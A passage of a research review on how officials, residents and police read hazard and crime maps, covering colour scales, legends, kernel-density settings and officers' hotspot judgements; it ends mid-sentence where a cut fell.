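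Ray and colleagues ran 14 focus groups with 102 people. Participants in every group were interested in comparing crime rates across neighbourhoods. Some pointed out, unprompted, that pubs and nightclubs could lead people who don't know an area to think it is more dangerous than it is. Focus groups can't show how common this reasoning is.

In June 2020, Engel et al. (2022) randomly showed residents of the American state of Georgia a map of either the number of Covid-19 cases or the rate, to study the effect on perceived risk and support for public health measures. Researchers could use the same design for crime maps, with the two areas from the earlier burglary example, where A had three times the density of burglaries and B had four times the rate per household. They could ask residents in which area a household is more likely to have a burglary, and the correct answer would be B.

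Surveying residents again some weeks later would also help. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, *Mind the Gap* found that information about falling crime made people feel safer and trust the police more, but these effects tended to weaken over time. The experiment varied whether people got the information and did not compare map formats. A difference between the effects of dot maps and density maps might fade in the same way, or it might return each time someone opens the map.

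### Recent crime maps

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the Redlands or Portland experiments with recent crime maps. The British government has announced £4 million for a real-time interactive crime map of England and Wales, and Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner, writes in *Crime mapping in the AI era* that the old arguments about whether such maps frighten people have returned. He thinks accurate maps help people correct mistaken ideas about crime, but he bases this on experience with an early police map in West Yorkshire, not on a trial.

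Newer work on official information about crime is only indirectly relevant. Wang (2026), in *The "Information Paradox" in crime prevention*, surveyed 687 residents of Nanjing about crime-prevention notices. People who had seen notices at their building's entrance tended to feel safer, while those who had seen them in lift lobbies tended to feel less safe. Wang did not randomise the notices, and building managers may put up more of them where thefts have already happened. *A Fuzzy Logic Framework for Community-Aware Crime Hotspot Detection* (2026) presents a map of Bern with zones coloured by risk level, but only as a proof of concept.

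*Building A Civic Tool for Community-Police Engagement to Adapt Neighborhood Policing* (2026) describes a website where police can see recorded incidents beside survey results about where residents feel unsafe. It gives the example of a park that has no recorded crimes but that many people avoid. Victims may not have reported what happened there, or there may be no robberies because people who are afraid of the park stay out of it. An officer who concluded from the lack of recorded crimes that the residents are wrong about the park might therefore be mistaken.

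## Surveys of officials and the public reading hazard maps

A hazard map gives each town a value, so researchers can check whether people read it correctly, which they can't do with a question about fear of crime because it has no right answer. Researchers have tested how people read maps of volcanic ash, earthquakes and floods. Some surveyed the emergency managers and planners who act on such maps, and others surveyed a cross-section of the public.

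Thompson and colleagues drew their ash maps in several styles to test how New Zealanders who might use such maps at work would read them. They interviewed four volcano scientists and ten people from fields such as emergency management, planning and public health. They then surveyed 110 people online. Of these, 32 were physical or earth scientists and the other 78 were mainly officials, including emergency managers, government staff and people who run infrastructure. About 88% of all respondents had a university degree, and 69% had some experience or memory of volcanic activity, so they were probably better prepared than most readers.

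### Reading one town's probability

Each survey participant used three maps of the same data to estimate the probability of at least 1 mm of ash at the town of Whakatane after an eruption of the volcano Tarawera. The true value ranged from about 40 to 45% across the town. One map had continuous shading, one had bins ten percentage points wide, and one combined shading with a labelled contour line every ten percentage points.

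People were most likely to overestimate or underestimate the probability with the shaded map. About half also gave a single figure with that map, although the town covers 78 square kilometres and the probability varies within it. Most people gave a range with the other two maps. Answers were most accurate with the isopleth map, where readers could see which two lines the town lay between and use the shading to judge which was closer. Of those who gave a range for that map, 17.9% narrowed it to five percentage points, more than with either of the other maps.

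The comparison favours the isopleths in two ways. People answered the questions about them last, after estimating the same town's probability twice. The bins limited how precise an answer could be, because Whakatane was mostly in the 35–44% class.

People's descriptions of the hazard in words barely differed between the maps. More than half called it "medium" whichever map they used, and 72% used the same word for all three, even though their numerical estimates varied. A survey with only "low", "medium" and "high" as possible answers would have missed most of the reading errors.

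Thompson and colleagues found a much larger effect when they tested a hazard curve, a graph of the probability of exceeding each thickness of ash at one place. One version showed the average with lines for the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the other shaded the area between those lines and labelled it an 80% confidence interval. People chose the best of six statements about each version.

| | Percentile lines | Confidence band |
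|---|---|---|
| Chose the best statement | 12.6% | 70.3% |
| Took the 10th percentile to mean 10% confidence | more than 46% | 7.9% |
| Found the curve difficult or very difficult | 71.9% | 41.6% |

Guessing would have produced about 17% correct answers, so the percentile lines led people to a particular wrong answer. Readers saw the band second, so practice may have helped, but practice is unlikely to explain such a large difference. These readers knew they were struggling, unlike the Polish pupils who rated the smoothest windmill map easiest. Agencies sometimes publish whole maps of a low or high percentile, and the percentile label alone would probably confuse many officials.

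### Blue as a sign of safety

In the interviews, Thompson and colleagues also showed the ash probabilities in two colour schemes. On the red-yellow map, people read the pale yellow areas as having some hazard. The same areas were blue on the blue-yellow-red map, and one official's first impression was that "blue would be safe". The strong contrast also made the danger zone look smaller. Another official said the map clearly showed which area to worry about, and that nowhere else in the district mattered.

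If a red-and-blue map used blue for probabilities below 30%, a town with a 25% chance of ash would look safe, although it would get ash in one eruption out of four. The legend would give the correct probability, but a planner who sorted the towns into red and blue might never check it.

Among respondents who preferred one of these two schemes, 64% of officials chose blue-yellow-red and 59% of scientists chose red-yellow. Officials liked dividing the map into zones. One wrote that government planners were unlikely to pay attention to anywhere in a cold colour, so the map-maker should choose carefully where the colours change from cold to warm. The zones that officials found useful therefore also made low probabilities look like no danger.

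The evidence that people read blue as safe comes from respondents' comments. Thompson and colleagues didn't ask anyone to mark the safe places on each map, so they couldn't measure how common the mistake was. About 67% of respondents said that colour affected how much hazard they perceived, but people are not always good at judging what influences them. Colour associations may also vary between cultures. Red is a colour of life in Māori culture, for example, and only 3% of respondents identified as Māori.

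Blue has another meaning on flood maps, where it suggests water, so a darker blue can mean deeper water and more danger. *Enhancing Risk Perception and Information Communication* (2026) describes a study of Taiwan's flood map in which about half of the participants preferred shades of blue for depth and the rest preferred warning colours. In an experiment with 40 people, a scale from blue to red took more effort to read than an all-blue one, but people who used it perceived more risk and remembered the flood information better. Only ten people used each combination of colours and controls, and the stronger sense of risk was not necessarily more accurate.

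The Taiwanese researchers also found that 83% of users in a trial of the existing map did not clearly understand how severe the listed rainfall amounts were, although they had to choose one before they could see the flood depths. Changing the colour scale would not solve this problem, because a user might read the depth on a street correctly and still not know whether an ordinary or an exceptional storm would produce it.

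### Redesigning the German earthquake map

Germany's official earthquake hazard map used a rainbow scale with 16 classes to show the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. In *Criteria-based visualization design for hazard maps*, Schneider, Cotton and Schweizer (2023) reviewed the research on colours and classes and used it to redesign the map.

There were five criteria for the colours. Readers should see an obvious order, equal steps should look equal, and neighbouring colours should be easy to tell apart. The colours should suggest danger where there is danger, and people with colour-vision deficiency should be able to read them. The classes should group similar values together, be no more numerous than the pattern needs, and break at meaningful values.

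The new map has eight classes, from pale yellow through orange and red to dark brown. One break is at 0.4 metres per second squared, the level above which German rules require earthquake-resistant design for ordinary buildings. Schneider and colleagues placed the other breaks with Fisher's method, which makes the values within each class as similar as possible by minimising

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in k}(x_i - \bar{x}_k)^2$$

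where *xᵢ* is the value at place *i* and *x̄ₖ* is the average of class *k*. If the values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10, two classes of equal size would put the 4 with the 9 and 10. Fisher's method puts it with the 1, 2 and 3, which lowers the sum from 22.7 to 5.5.

Schneider and colleagues tested the redesign on 38 early-career researchers in the natural sciences and engineering, who each used both maps in random order. The participants read values from the maps and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Damaging shaking may be expected in Düsseldorf". The city is near a high-hazard zone but not in it.

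| Result | Original map | Redesigned map | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a city's highest hazard level correctly | 71.9% | 77.2% | No |
| Recognised that hazard changes gradually from place to place | 36.8% | 81.6% | Yes |
| Recognised that damaging shaking can happen where mapped hazard is low | 60.5% | 89.5% | Yes |
| Judged correctly whether a borderline city needs earthquake-resistant design | 34.2% | 65.8% | Not after correction for several tests |

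The redesign did not clearly help people read values. About 85% of the mistakes on either map were only one class off, often because a city extended across several colours. The redesign did more to help people recognise that places outside the brightest zones can also have damaging earthquakes. It was partly meant to counter the belief that earthquakes threaten only places that have had them before, but the researchers tested this indirectly, through statements about particular cities. They didn't ask where people thought past earthquakes had happened.

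These gains may also overstate how much people understood. For every statement about a property of the hazard, agreement counted as the right answer. A map that made the whole country look more dangerous would score well even if readers understood nothing new, and the redesign replaced a lot of green and blue with orange. The question about building rules is a better check. Freiburg needs earthquake-resistant design but Frankfurt does not, so too much alarm could lead to a wrong answer. The improvement on that question was large, but with only 38 people it did not meet the stricter significance threshold used when running several tests.

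Mohadjer, Ergün and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Expert Understanding of Hazard Maps*, showed the same two maps to 20 visitors at a public science event in Tübingen. When asked for the hazard level of a city, eight of nine people with the redesigned map answered correctly, compared with three of nine with the rainbow map. An exact test on these 18 answers gives a p-value just under 0.05, but this was only one of several questions, and the differences between the maps were generally not significant. The redesign may help the public more than it helps researchers, who may cope better with 16 colours, but the study was too small to tell.

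*Does updating natural hazard maps to reflect best practices increase viewer comprehension* reports an experiment in which 75 university students used either an existing interactive hazard map or a version updated to follow published recommendations. Students with the updated map did not understand it significantly better than those with the existing map. The researchers suggest that the existing map was already better than most, which would leave less to improve.

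### Right and wrong answers in Switzerland

Marti, Stauffacher and Wiemer (2019), in *Difficulties in explaining complex issues with maps*, tested the Swiss earthquake service's maps in a national survey of 491 people from the German- and French-speaking parts of the country. The survey gives a better idea of how the public would read hazard maps, because its sample largely matched the population in gender, language and education, and 86% of the participants had never seen the main hazard map before.

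That map is similar to the German one and uses colours from yellow to red to show the strength of shaking at a fixed probability. The service had also made two other types of map to answer questions that people ask. Magnitude maps show the chance of an earthquake of at least a given size nearby. Effect maps show the chance of shaking of at least a given intensity, which is based on what people feel and what gets damaged. Each participant answered questions about the main map and one of the other types.

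| Task | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Say which of two towns has the higher hazard | 93.5% |
| Recognise that no part of Switzerland is free of earthquake hazard | 76.4% |
| Choose the right one of three magnitude maps for a question about magnitude 6 | 56.6% |
| Choose the right one of three effect maps for a question about severe damage | 34.0% |

People did well at comparing two towns on the main map, although guessing would have been right half the time. They did worse when asked to pick the regions with the highest hazard from a list of nine. 84% chose Valais, about 60% chose Basel and 59% chose Grisons. Only 12% chose central Switzerland and 10% the Saint Gallen Rhine Valley, although Marti and colleagues counted both as right answers. People chose the Rhine Valley about as often as Ticino, which has low to moderate hazard. Central Switzerland and the Rhine Valley have a lower hazard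 than the other three right answers, so people who took "highest" literally may reasonably have left them out.

The effect maps were the hardest. People had to work out that "severe damage" corresponded to intensity VIII, and 54% chose the map for intensity VII instead. The 34% who chose correctly were about as many as would be expected from guessing among three maps. The magnitude question included the number 6, yet 35% chose the map for magnitude 5.

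When people had the right map in front of them, they were better at naming the towns most likely to be hit if the map showed magnitudes rather than effects. But with either type of map, at least 35% answered incorrectly when asked for the probability at Bern. The maps used continuous, rather faint colours, and users could not look up a value. Marti and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the colours and suspect that people skipped the three-sentence caption explaining each map.

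Marti and colleagues also asked about probabilities expressed in words. About 73% understood an event expected "within" 50 years as one that happens every 50 years on average. One wrong option was that the event was certain to happen before the period ended, and choosing it is the same kind of mistake as taking a probability for a definite forecast. For a damaging earthquake with a 60% probability, 72.5% chose either "quite plausible" or "almost certain". The researchers counted both as correct because they considered the phrases too similar to separate. In English, at least, "almost certain" is too strong for 60%, so actual understanding may be lower.

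In two workshops, 23 architects and engineers, none of them specialists in earthquake-resistant building, used the service's website and did no better than the public. Marti and colleagues concluded that interactive access had not helped. But the workshop groups had to find the right map among 45, while members of the public were shown the relevant maps. The website also did not let users zoom in or click for a value. The result is therefore a criticism of that website and can't be taken as evidence against interactive maps in general.

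In an *Interactive comment* on the study, Wagner (2019) objected that the researchers had decided what people should learn from the maps without finding out what residents and architects needed to know. A homeowner deciding on insurance, for instance, may never need to distinguish intensity VII from VIII. But the low score on that question matters to the earthquake service because it had made the effect maps for the public.

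### Low danger taken for none

About three-quarters of the people who saw the yellow-red Swiss hazard map recognised that nowhere in the country was free of hazard. Far fewer people answered a similar question correctly in a later Swiss survey, which used maps with blue at the low end of the scale. *Designing understandable, action-oriented, and well-perceived earthquake risk maps* reports this later survey, which tested designs for the country's first public earthquake risk map with 593 people between 29 December 2022 and 9 January 2023.

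Only 41.8% recognised that no region was free of earthquake risk, and only 25.6% recognised that towns in blue areas could suffer severe damage. These answers fit the comments of the New Zealand officials who took blue for safe, but the two Swiss surveys differed in more than colour, since one asked about hazard and the other about risk, and the questions took different forms. Some of the error also came from what people already believed. Before they saw the map, only 16% rejected the claim that strong earthquakes happen only in Valais and the Basel region.

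The survey compared three colour scales and found no difference in how many questions people answered correctly. But all three scales ran from blue to red and differed only in the colours between, so the survey could not show whether removing the blue would help. Researchers could test this by giving some people a map that starts with blue and others a map that starts with yellow, then asking everyone the same question about a town at the low end of the scale.

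The 2035 Initiative's *Sea-level rise maps can decrease risk perceptions in coastal communities* summarises a 2024 experiment by Mildenberger, Sahn and colleagues with Americans living near the coast. According to PreventionWeb, seeing a map of projected flooding in their neighbourhood made people less concerned about their own property, even when the map showed it flooding by 2100. Among people just outside the projected flood zone, the map lowered perceived personal harm by 0.50 points.

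Some of that reassurance may be reasonable for people just outside the zone, as long as they don't treat the line as exact. It is harder to justify for people inside the zone, unless they had expected worse or thought 2100 was too far away to affect them. A related experiment with 2,201 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, also summarised by the 2035 Initiative, found lower concern in many postcodes where the map showed some flooding. The researchers suggest that the maps made people think about their own property and forget about shared roads and local businesses. In the later experiment, information about longer commutes made people more concerned.

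### Hazard taken for risk

The Swiss risk map shows an index that combines the deaths and the cost of building damage expected from earthquakes over 100 years. The calculation includes hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the ground beneath the buildings.

Before showing participants the map, the researchers asked them to explain earthquake risk in their own words. Of the 593 participants, 312 described the chance of an earthquake, 75 mentioned expected damage, and three named all four parts of the risk calculation. Most answers left out harm, though naming all four parts is a lot to ask of people with no training.

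They made the same mistake with the map in front of them. Only 29.5% recognised that red did not mark the places where future earthquakes were most likely. With random guessing between true and false, about half would have been right.

Mistaking a risk map for a hazard map is easy to miss in Basel and Valais, where hazard and risk are both high. But participants also often named Geneva as a place with high risk, and Marti and colleagues list the Lake Geneva region among those with low to moderate hazard. Someone who read the risk colours as hazard would therefore expect more earthquakes around Geneva than the hazard map indicates.

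An invented village and city show how far apart the two quantities can be.

| Over 100 years | Village | City |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of a damaging earthquake | 20% | 10% |
| Deaths if it happens | 5 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 20 |
| Expected deaths per 1,000 residents | 1 | 0.1 |

A map of total expected deaths would show the city in red and the village in blue, even though an earthquake is twice as likely in the village and each villager is ten times as likely as a city resident to be killed. A reader who knows that the map shows risk can still wrongly assume that a red area is more dangerous for each resident. This is the same mistake as reading the density of burglaries as the risk to each household.

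People also read risk into maps that show only hazard. In Thompson and colleagues' survey, officials wrote about risk much more often when asked about the blue-yellow-red ash map than when asked about the red-yellow one. One official liked the blue-yellow-red map because the blue played down the less likely areas and allowed a "more risk-based focus", although the map contained no information about people, buildings or crops.

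### What the words and numbers in a legend can do

The Swiss risk-map survey also compared six legends. Some used only words, such as low and high, while others added numbers for deaths and costs, an index, or both. Each participant saw one of the 18 combinations of legend and colour scale, and about 100 people saw each legend.

The type of legend did not significantly affect how many of the nine statements about the map people judged correctly. The average was about five. With groups of this size, the survey could have missed a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations, so a small benefit is still possible.

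Combining words with numbers did help people understand the risk categories. Those who saw numbers were also more likely to write that the map showed deaths and financial losses. According to the survey's summary, the combined legend led to "more accurate interpretations", but this applies to the categories and not to the map as a whole. People could match a colour to "high risk" and know that the number beside it referred to deaths, yet still believe that red marked the places where an earthquake was most likely.

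A more direct remedy would be to state beside the legend that red areas can have fewer earthquakes than blue ones. None of the six legends did this. People might not read the statement either, since few seem to have used the captions in the earlier Swiss survey. Readers who are already worried may be especially likely to miss it. In the eye-tracking study *Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making*, people who already saw the danger as high paid less attention to the map's content.

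The wording of probabilities seems to matter less than the choice of colours, at least for educated readers. Thompson and colleagues offered legends with "25% probability", "1 in 4 likelihood" or both. About 73% of people said the wording did not change the level of hazard they saw, while 15% thought "1 in 4" made it seem greater. Just over half preferred both. In the interviews, officials trusted the word "probability" more than "likelihood", and "chance" reminded people of gambling. One official thought a 10% probability was more definite than a 10% likelihood. Thompson and colleagues did not test whether any of these wordings led to better estimates.

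Education and skill with numbers probably affect how well a legend works. In both Swiss surveys, people who rated themselves better with numbers gave more right answers, and people with degrees did better on at least some questions. A legend that works for New Zealand officials or German researchers may therefore be too difficult for many residents who receive the same map.

### Preferences and better decisions

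Map-makers often ask users what they want. *Centering Users When Designing Earthquake and Aftershock Products* (McBride and Schneider, 2025) describes workshops with emergency managers, engineers, rescue teams, journalists and health officials from the United States, Mexico and El Salvador. Many asked for maps of the shaking to expect from aftershocks, but the colours and file formats they needed differed by profession and institution. They also wanted different forecast periods at different times after the main earthquake. Workshops are a good way to discover such needs, but they don't show whether people read the resulting maps correctly.

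The Swiss public preferred a blue-brown-red scale for the risk map, and the earthquake service adopted it although its designers had not favoured it at first. This scale made people more willing to take precautions than the other two did, and more people who saw it noticed that the whole Central Plateau had a raised risk. But they did not answer more of the nine statements correctly. Whichever map people saw, their willingness to take precautions remained low, at an average of 2.5 out of 5, and their awareness of the risk did not change significantly.

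A map may also be the wrong format for some decisions. In *Effects of flood hazard visualization format on house purchasing decisions* (2018), Dobson and colleagues asked people to choose between the houses in 108 pairs. The flood information came as official British maps, tables of flood levels and frequencies, or graphs with a cartoon house for scale. According to Marti and colleagues, the maps led to the least accurate decisions. But *Seeing the hazard* reports that people's estimates of a flood's size were closest to what the researchers had in mind when the warning included a map.

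The difference is probably due to the task. People choosing between two houses already know where the houses are and need to compare how often and how deeply each would flood, which is easy with a table. After a flood warning, people need to know how far the water will spread and whether it will reach their home, and a map can show that at a glance.

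## Observed sessions with residents, data specialists and police

In most of the earlier experiments and surveys, people saw a finished map with a preset bandwidth and could not see how a different one would change the map. In Milwaukee, Haque and colleagues gave 60 people a crime map with adjustable settings, watched them use it, and then interviewed them. The sessions took place between May and August 2019 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each.

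The 60 participants were 39 residents with no background in crime analysis, 14 people with experience in software engineering or data science, and seven police department employees who had used crime maps before. Haque and colleagues approached about eight departments in the county, but officers were busy and often wary of researchers. The study's findings about police therefore come from seven people in and around one city, and their tools and habits may have changed since 2019. Of all the participants, 49 were aged 30 or under.

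### The map and its settings

The map showed one month of robberies, larcenies or vehicle thefts from city records. It opened with default settings, and three menus offered alternatives.

| Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the hills (bandwidth) | 0.005 | 0.0025, 0.0075 or 0.01 |
| Shape of the hills (kernel) | Bell (Gaussian) | Cone (linear), dome (Epanechnikov) or flat top (tophat) |
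| Way of measuring distance | Straight line (Euclidean) | Along a street grid (Manhattan) or by the longer leg only (Chebyshev) |

The distance setting controls how the program measures from the centre of a hill. A place 300 m east and 400 m north of a robbery is 500 m away in a straight line, 700 m away along a grid of streets, and 400 m away if only the longer of the two legs counts.

The bandwidths are probably in degrees of latitude and longitude. In Milwaukee, 0.005 degrees is about 560 m from north to south and 410 m from east to west. Two tight clusters on a north–south line would then merge if they were less than about 1.1 km apart with the default settings, or 2.2 km with the widest bandwidth. At the same bandwidth, the other kernels would also make the map much less smooth than the Gaussian kernel does, as the quartic kernel did with the two burglary clusters.

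Haque and colleagues explained the settings at the start, and each menu had a help button. They used three maps of increasing difficulty. Map A had distinct clusters, map B had clusters with blurred edges, and map C had clusters that merged, with only slight differences in density. Participants estimated the minimum and maximum number of hotspots on each map. They then estimated how many green circles the map needed, each the size of the area one police unit could patrol, and placed five where they would be most useful.

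### Counting hotspots

All three groups counted too many hotspots. The study's appendix gives the average difference between their estimates and what Haque and colleagues call the "actual" number.

| Group | Minimum estimate | Maximum estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 8.8 too high | 13.6 too high |
| Police | 13.4 too high | 18.3 too high |
| Technical participants | 15.6 too high | 21.2 too high |

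In the main text, Haque and colleagues write that residents and technical participants both came much closer to the right number than the police did. The appendix supports this for the residents but contradicts it for the technical participants, who were the furthest off. Knowing how to program or analyse data evidently didn't help people agree with the researchers about what counts as a hotspot.

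The estimates also look overconfident. If Haque and colleagues compared the minimum and maximum estimates with the same number, the average range was only about five hotspots wide, and even its lower end was 9 to 16 hotspots too high. Someone properly unsure how many hotspots a blurred map contained should have given a much wider range.

Whether these were mistakes depends on how Haque and colleagues arrived at the "actual" number of hotspots. They describe it as the number predicted by kernel density estimation, but a count also requires a cut-off and a rule for whether a patch with three peaks is one hotspot or three. They don't give their rule. If a map has five patches above the cut-off, each with three peaks, and the researchers counted each patch as one hotspot, a participant who counted the peaks would answer 15, which is ten too high, without having misread anything.

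The correct number of hotspots also changes with the bandwidth. If participants changed the settings before counting, they were using a different map from the one the researchers had in mind. This could have inflated the estimates of the technical participants and residents, who often tried other settings, but not those of the police, who never did. An earlier student poster on Milwaukee crime by one of the researchers, Weathington (2018), found that small changes in settings greatly changed the results of another clustering method, which often put the whole city into a single cluster.

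Police may also use the word "hotspot" for something smaller than a coloured patch. The College of Policing's *Hot spots policing*, guidance for British forces, says an officer in the centre of a hot spot should be able to see most of it. A patch made with a bandwidth of several hundred metres could contain many such places. The Milwaukee police used their knowledge of the streets to look for individual road junctions inside the patches, while residents and technical participants talked about whole neighbourhoods.

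But American police don't all use the narrow definition. Koper (2014) found in *Assessing the Practice of Hot Spots Policing* that agencies commonly described hotspots as very small places but also as larger areas. The National Policing Institute cites a 2008 survey in which some agencies counted neighbourhoods or entire patrol beats as hotspots. One Milwaukee participant defined a hotspot as an area where a patrol officer already is. A better experiment would tell participants what to count, or ask them to mark each hotspot on the map so the researchers could see what they had counted.

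One or two people could also account for the difference between police and residents. The study had seven police, so an increase of 30 in one officer's minimum would raise the group's average by more than four, nearly the whole gap.

### Placing the patrol cars

Most residents and technical participants spread their five circles across the city so that as many neighbourhoods as possible would see some police. Several tried to work out how long a car would take to drive around one circle before they placed the next. The police participants put their circles close together and asked for more, because they thought five were too few to cover the hotspots.

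The police wanted officers to be close enough to help each other quickly. At 30 km/h, a car 1 km away arrives in two minutes and a car 6 km away takes twelve. A heat map doesn't show how quickly officers can reach each other, and a resident who has never waited for backup is unlikely to think of it. Police also considered the specialised patrol zones that their superiors sometimes set up when crime rises in an area.

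The two patterns serve different aims, so neither shows that a group misread the map. Haque and colleagues didn't score the placements, but they could have counted how many of the next month's crimes fell inside each person's circles, as Chainey and colleagues did with their London hotspots. That score wouldn't include response times, and an officer could reasonably accept a lower score in exchange for faster help.

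### Staying with the first map

None of the seven police participants changed any settings, even when the researchers urged them to. They spent a long time studying the map as it was and connected its hotspots to roads and junctions they knew. Residents and technical participants were much more willing to experiment, and some made a game of guessing what each change would do.

Haque and colleagues had expected the police to explore the most. They interpret the result as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one gets. In their view, the police used the map to confirm what they already believed about the city and didn't look for anything new.

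The police certainly overlooked the settings, but possibly for reasons other than anchoring. One officer, when urged to try another map, said the default was fine because algorithms are usually designed to give "some satisfactory outcomes". This sounds more like trust in the designer than anchoring. That trust would be reasonable if a specialist had chosen the default to suit the city and the crime, but many programs choose one by a simple formula.

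Professional analysts may keep the default settings because they don't understand the alternatives. For *Exploring the Impact of (Not) Changing Default Settings in Algorithmic Crime Mapping*, Haque, Weathington and Guha (2019) interviewed 13 crime analysts and six community organisers in the Milwaukee and Chicago area. They asked about k-means, a method that divides crimes into a chosen number of clusters. All the analysts had master's degrees and had taken some statistics, but several didn't know what the options in their software did. One had never heard of any way to measure distance other than a straight line. Another recognised few of the options on the menu and accepted the defaults.

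Some analysts did choose the number of clusters themselves, but they followed custom. One always divided Milwaukee into five clusters because colleagues had said to when the analyst started the job. The people who make a department's maps may therefore overlook the settings for the same reasons as the people who read them. Lack of knowledge is a less convincing reason in the later sessions, where the researchers had explained the menus, though a short explanation may not be enough to make someone comfortable with them.

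Time may also have played a part, since the police found the session more rushed than the other groups did and spent much of it interpreting the first map. They may also have had questions that the menus couldn't answer. They wanted to see district boundaries, links between different kinds of crime, and information from investigations. One officer wanted to know whether gang crime was rising on a street because it lay on the border of two districts or because the area had too few police, which changing the bandwidth would not have helped to answer.

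An experiment could test whether police keep the default because of anchoring or because they trust it, lack time or don't know the alternatives. Researchers would show half the police a smooth map first and the other half a sharp one, then give everyone the same second map. The two groups should give different answers about the second map if the first acts as an anchor, and about the same answers if the other explanations are right.

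The result may not hold for police in general either. Even if a third of all police would change the settings, about 6% of random samples of seven would include none of them.

### Self-rated performance

After the tasks, participants filled in NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental workload. People rate aspects of a task such as mental demand, time pressure, frustration and their own performance. They also pick which aspect in each pair contributed more to the workload, and these choices set the weight of each rating.

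All three groups found the work fairly demanding. On performance, the residents scored in the medium range (10–29), while the police and technical participants scored in the next range up (30–49), with the technical group averaging 45.6. Haque and colleagues take this to mean that these two groups were more confident in their results. If so, the residents were less confident but came closer to the researchers' number than the other two groups, which overcounted the most.

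These scores may not show overconfidence. On the standard questionnaire, the performance scale runs from good at the low end to poor at the high end, so a high score means that people think they did badly. Haque and colleagues also describe a scale running "from Good to Poor". Their interpretation is right only if they reversed it before calculating the scores, which they don't mention doing. However, the police and technical participants reported little frustration, which fits with their being satisfied with their work.

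The scores are also weighted, so a rating of 60 with a weight of 4 gives the same result as a rating of 80 with a weight of 3. A high score may mean only that performance mattered a lot to the person answering. The questionnaire covered the whole session, including the patrol circles, which had no right answer, so it doesn't measure how sure people were of their hotspot counts.

### What residents learned from the settings

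By trying different settings, residents learned that the hotspots were estimates whose size, smoothness and spacing depended on someone's choices. They had already heard in the brief introduction that different settings produce different maps, but Haque and colleagues report that residents understood this better after seeing how much the map changed. Residents could also check the results against neighbourhoods they knew.

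The program showed one map at a time, and residents found it frustrating to go back and forth. A few saved screenshots to compare maps side by side. Showing two bandwidths together would be an easy improvement for a public crime map.

The evidence for learning comes from observation and interviews, not from a test. Haque and colleagues could have asked people before and after the session what would happen to two neighbouring hotspots if the bandwidth doubled, and given some people a fixed map for comparison. Residents may also have liked things that didn't help them. Several preferred the easier maps because the large hotspots gave a quick overview, but the Polish pupils also found the smoothest windmill map easy and got most of their answers wrong.

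### Questions about the data

The interviews soon moved from the settings to the data. Residents asked whether police would use such maps to protect people or to find places to write more tickets. Some described police stopping Black drivers in the city for things that white drivers in the suburbs got away with. A technical participant described a feedback loop in which police go where the records show crime, find more because they are there, and then send even more officers.

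This loop is more serious for some crimes than for others. Police create the record when they stop a speeding driver or search someone for drugs, so more patrols can produce more recorded offences. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts themselves, so the loop should be weaker on maps of those crimes. People may still be less willing to call the police in some neighbourhoods than in others.

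The police had doubts about the data too. One pointed out that officers have to respond when a caller reports a "suspicious" person, even if the caller's only reason seems to be that the person is Black. *Understanding Law Enforcement and Common Peoples' Perspectives on Designing Explainable Crime Mapping* (Haque, Weathington and colleagues, 2020) draws on the same interviews. In it, one officer explains that a call may be recorded as a robbery and turn out to be something else. If nobody corrects the entry, it adds a hill to the map just as a real robbery would. The police in the study knew little about how their departments collected and processed such data.

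Some officers had worked with predictions in the field. One recalled that the team sometimes received a packet about a crime in its area, with predictions that didn't always match what the officers knew of the neighbourhood. Nobody had told them how the algorithm worked. Another officer wanted an interpretation with the numbers. Officers in this position can't tell whether to believe the map or their own experience, because either could be wrong.

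### Where officers think crime happens

Ratcliffe and McCullagh compared officers' beliefs with recorded crime more directly in *Chasing Ghosts?* (2001). They asked 65 patrol officers in three parts of Nottinghamshire to mark hotspots on blank street maps, then checked the marks against hotspots they had computed from police records with a kernel density surface and a Gi* test. These officers made up more than 80% of those on regular street duty in the three areas, and their stations had no crime maps at the time.

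The table combines the three areas. The last column shows what share of the marks would have landed in a hotspot if the officers had placed them at random.

| Crime | Marks inside a computed hotspot | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Residential burglary | 74% | 15% |
| Vehicle crime | 52% | 18% |
| Burglary of shops, schools and other premises | 41% | 13% |

Ratcliffe and McCullagh conclude that officers have a good picture of residential burglary and a poorer one of the other two crimes. Focus groups with the officers suggest why. Officers said vehicle crime was all over the place, although the computed maps showed clear hotspots. They rarely went to the scene of a vehicle crime, and a morning briefing might list 20 vehicle crimes and only two burglaries, which were much easier to remember. Officers also cared more about burglary because it upset victims more.

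Some of the differences come from the size of the hotspots. In one area, officers placed 66% of their marks for residential burglary inside a hotspot, compared with 41% for vehicle crime. But the burglary hotspots covered 14.2% of the ground and the vehicle-crime hotspots only 6.6%. The officers placed about five times as many burglary marks in hotspots as expected by chance, and about six times as many for vehicle crime. The size and number of the hotspots depended partly on the settings Ratcliffe and McCullagh chose, so the same officers would have scored differently with a different bandwidth or significance level.

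The dates also didn't match, because the researchers asked about crime between August 1997 and February 1998 but their latest full data ended in April 1997. Some marks that looked wrong may have been right by the time the officers made them. In another survey of British officers, McLaughlin, Johnson and colleagues (2007) found that officers had a fairly accurate idea of where homes had been burgled over the previous year but were less accurate about the previous two weeks, perhaps because short-term hotspots move around more. Officers might therefore learn more from a map of recent burglaries than from a map of the whole year. But the recent map would be based on fewer burglaries, so more of its hotspots would be due to chance.

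### Hot streets in Northern Ireland

Police officers in Northern Ireland could use their own software to draw areas for extra patrols, called Waymarkers. *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland* (Macbeth, 2015) compared 79 Waymarkers with recorded crime on 19,217 street segments, mostly stretches of road between two junctions. A segment counted as hot if its crime count was more than one standard deviation above the average for segments with at least one crime.

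| | Inside a Waymarker | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Hot segments | 99 | 164 |
| Other segments | 3,971 | 14,983 |

The officers missed 62% of the hot segments, and nearly 98% of the segments they included were not hot. Macbeth concludes that professional judgement is not an effective way to find hotspots and calls the result wasted effort. The thesis also gives an odds ratio of 2.28 and interprets it to mean that the Waymarkers included wrong streets more than twice as often as they identified hot ones. The ratio actually compares the odds of being inside a Waymarker:

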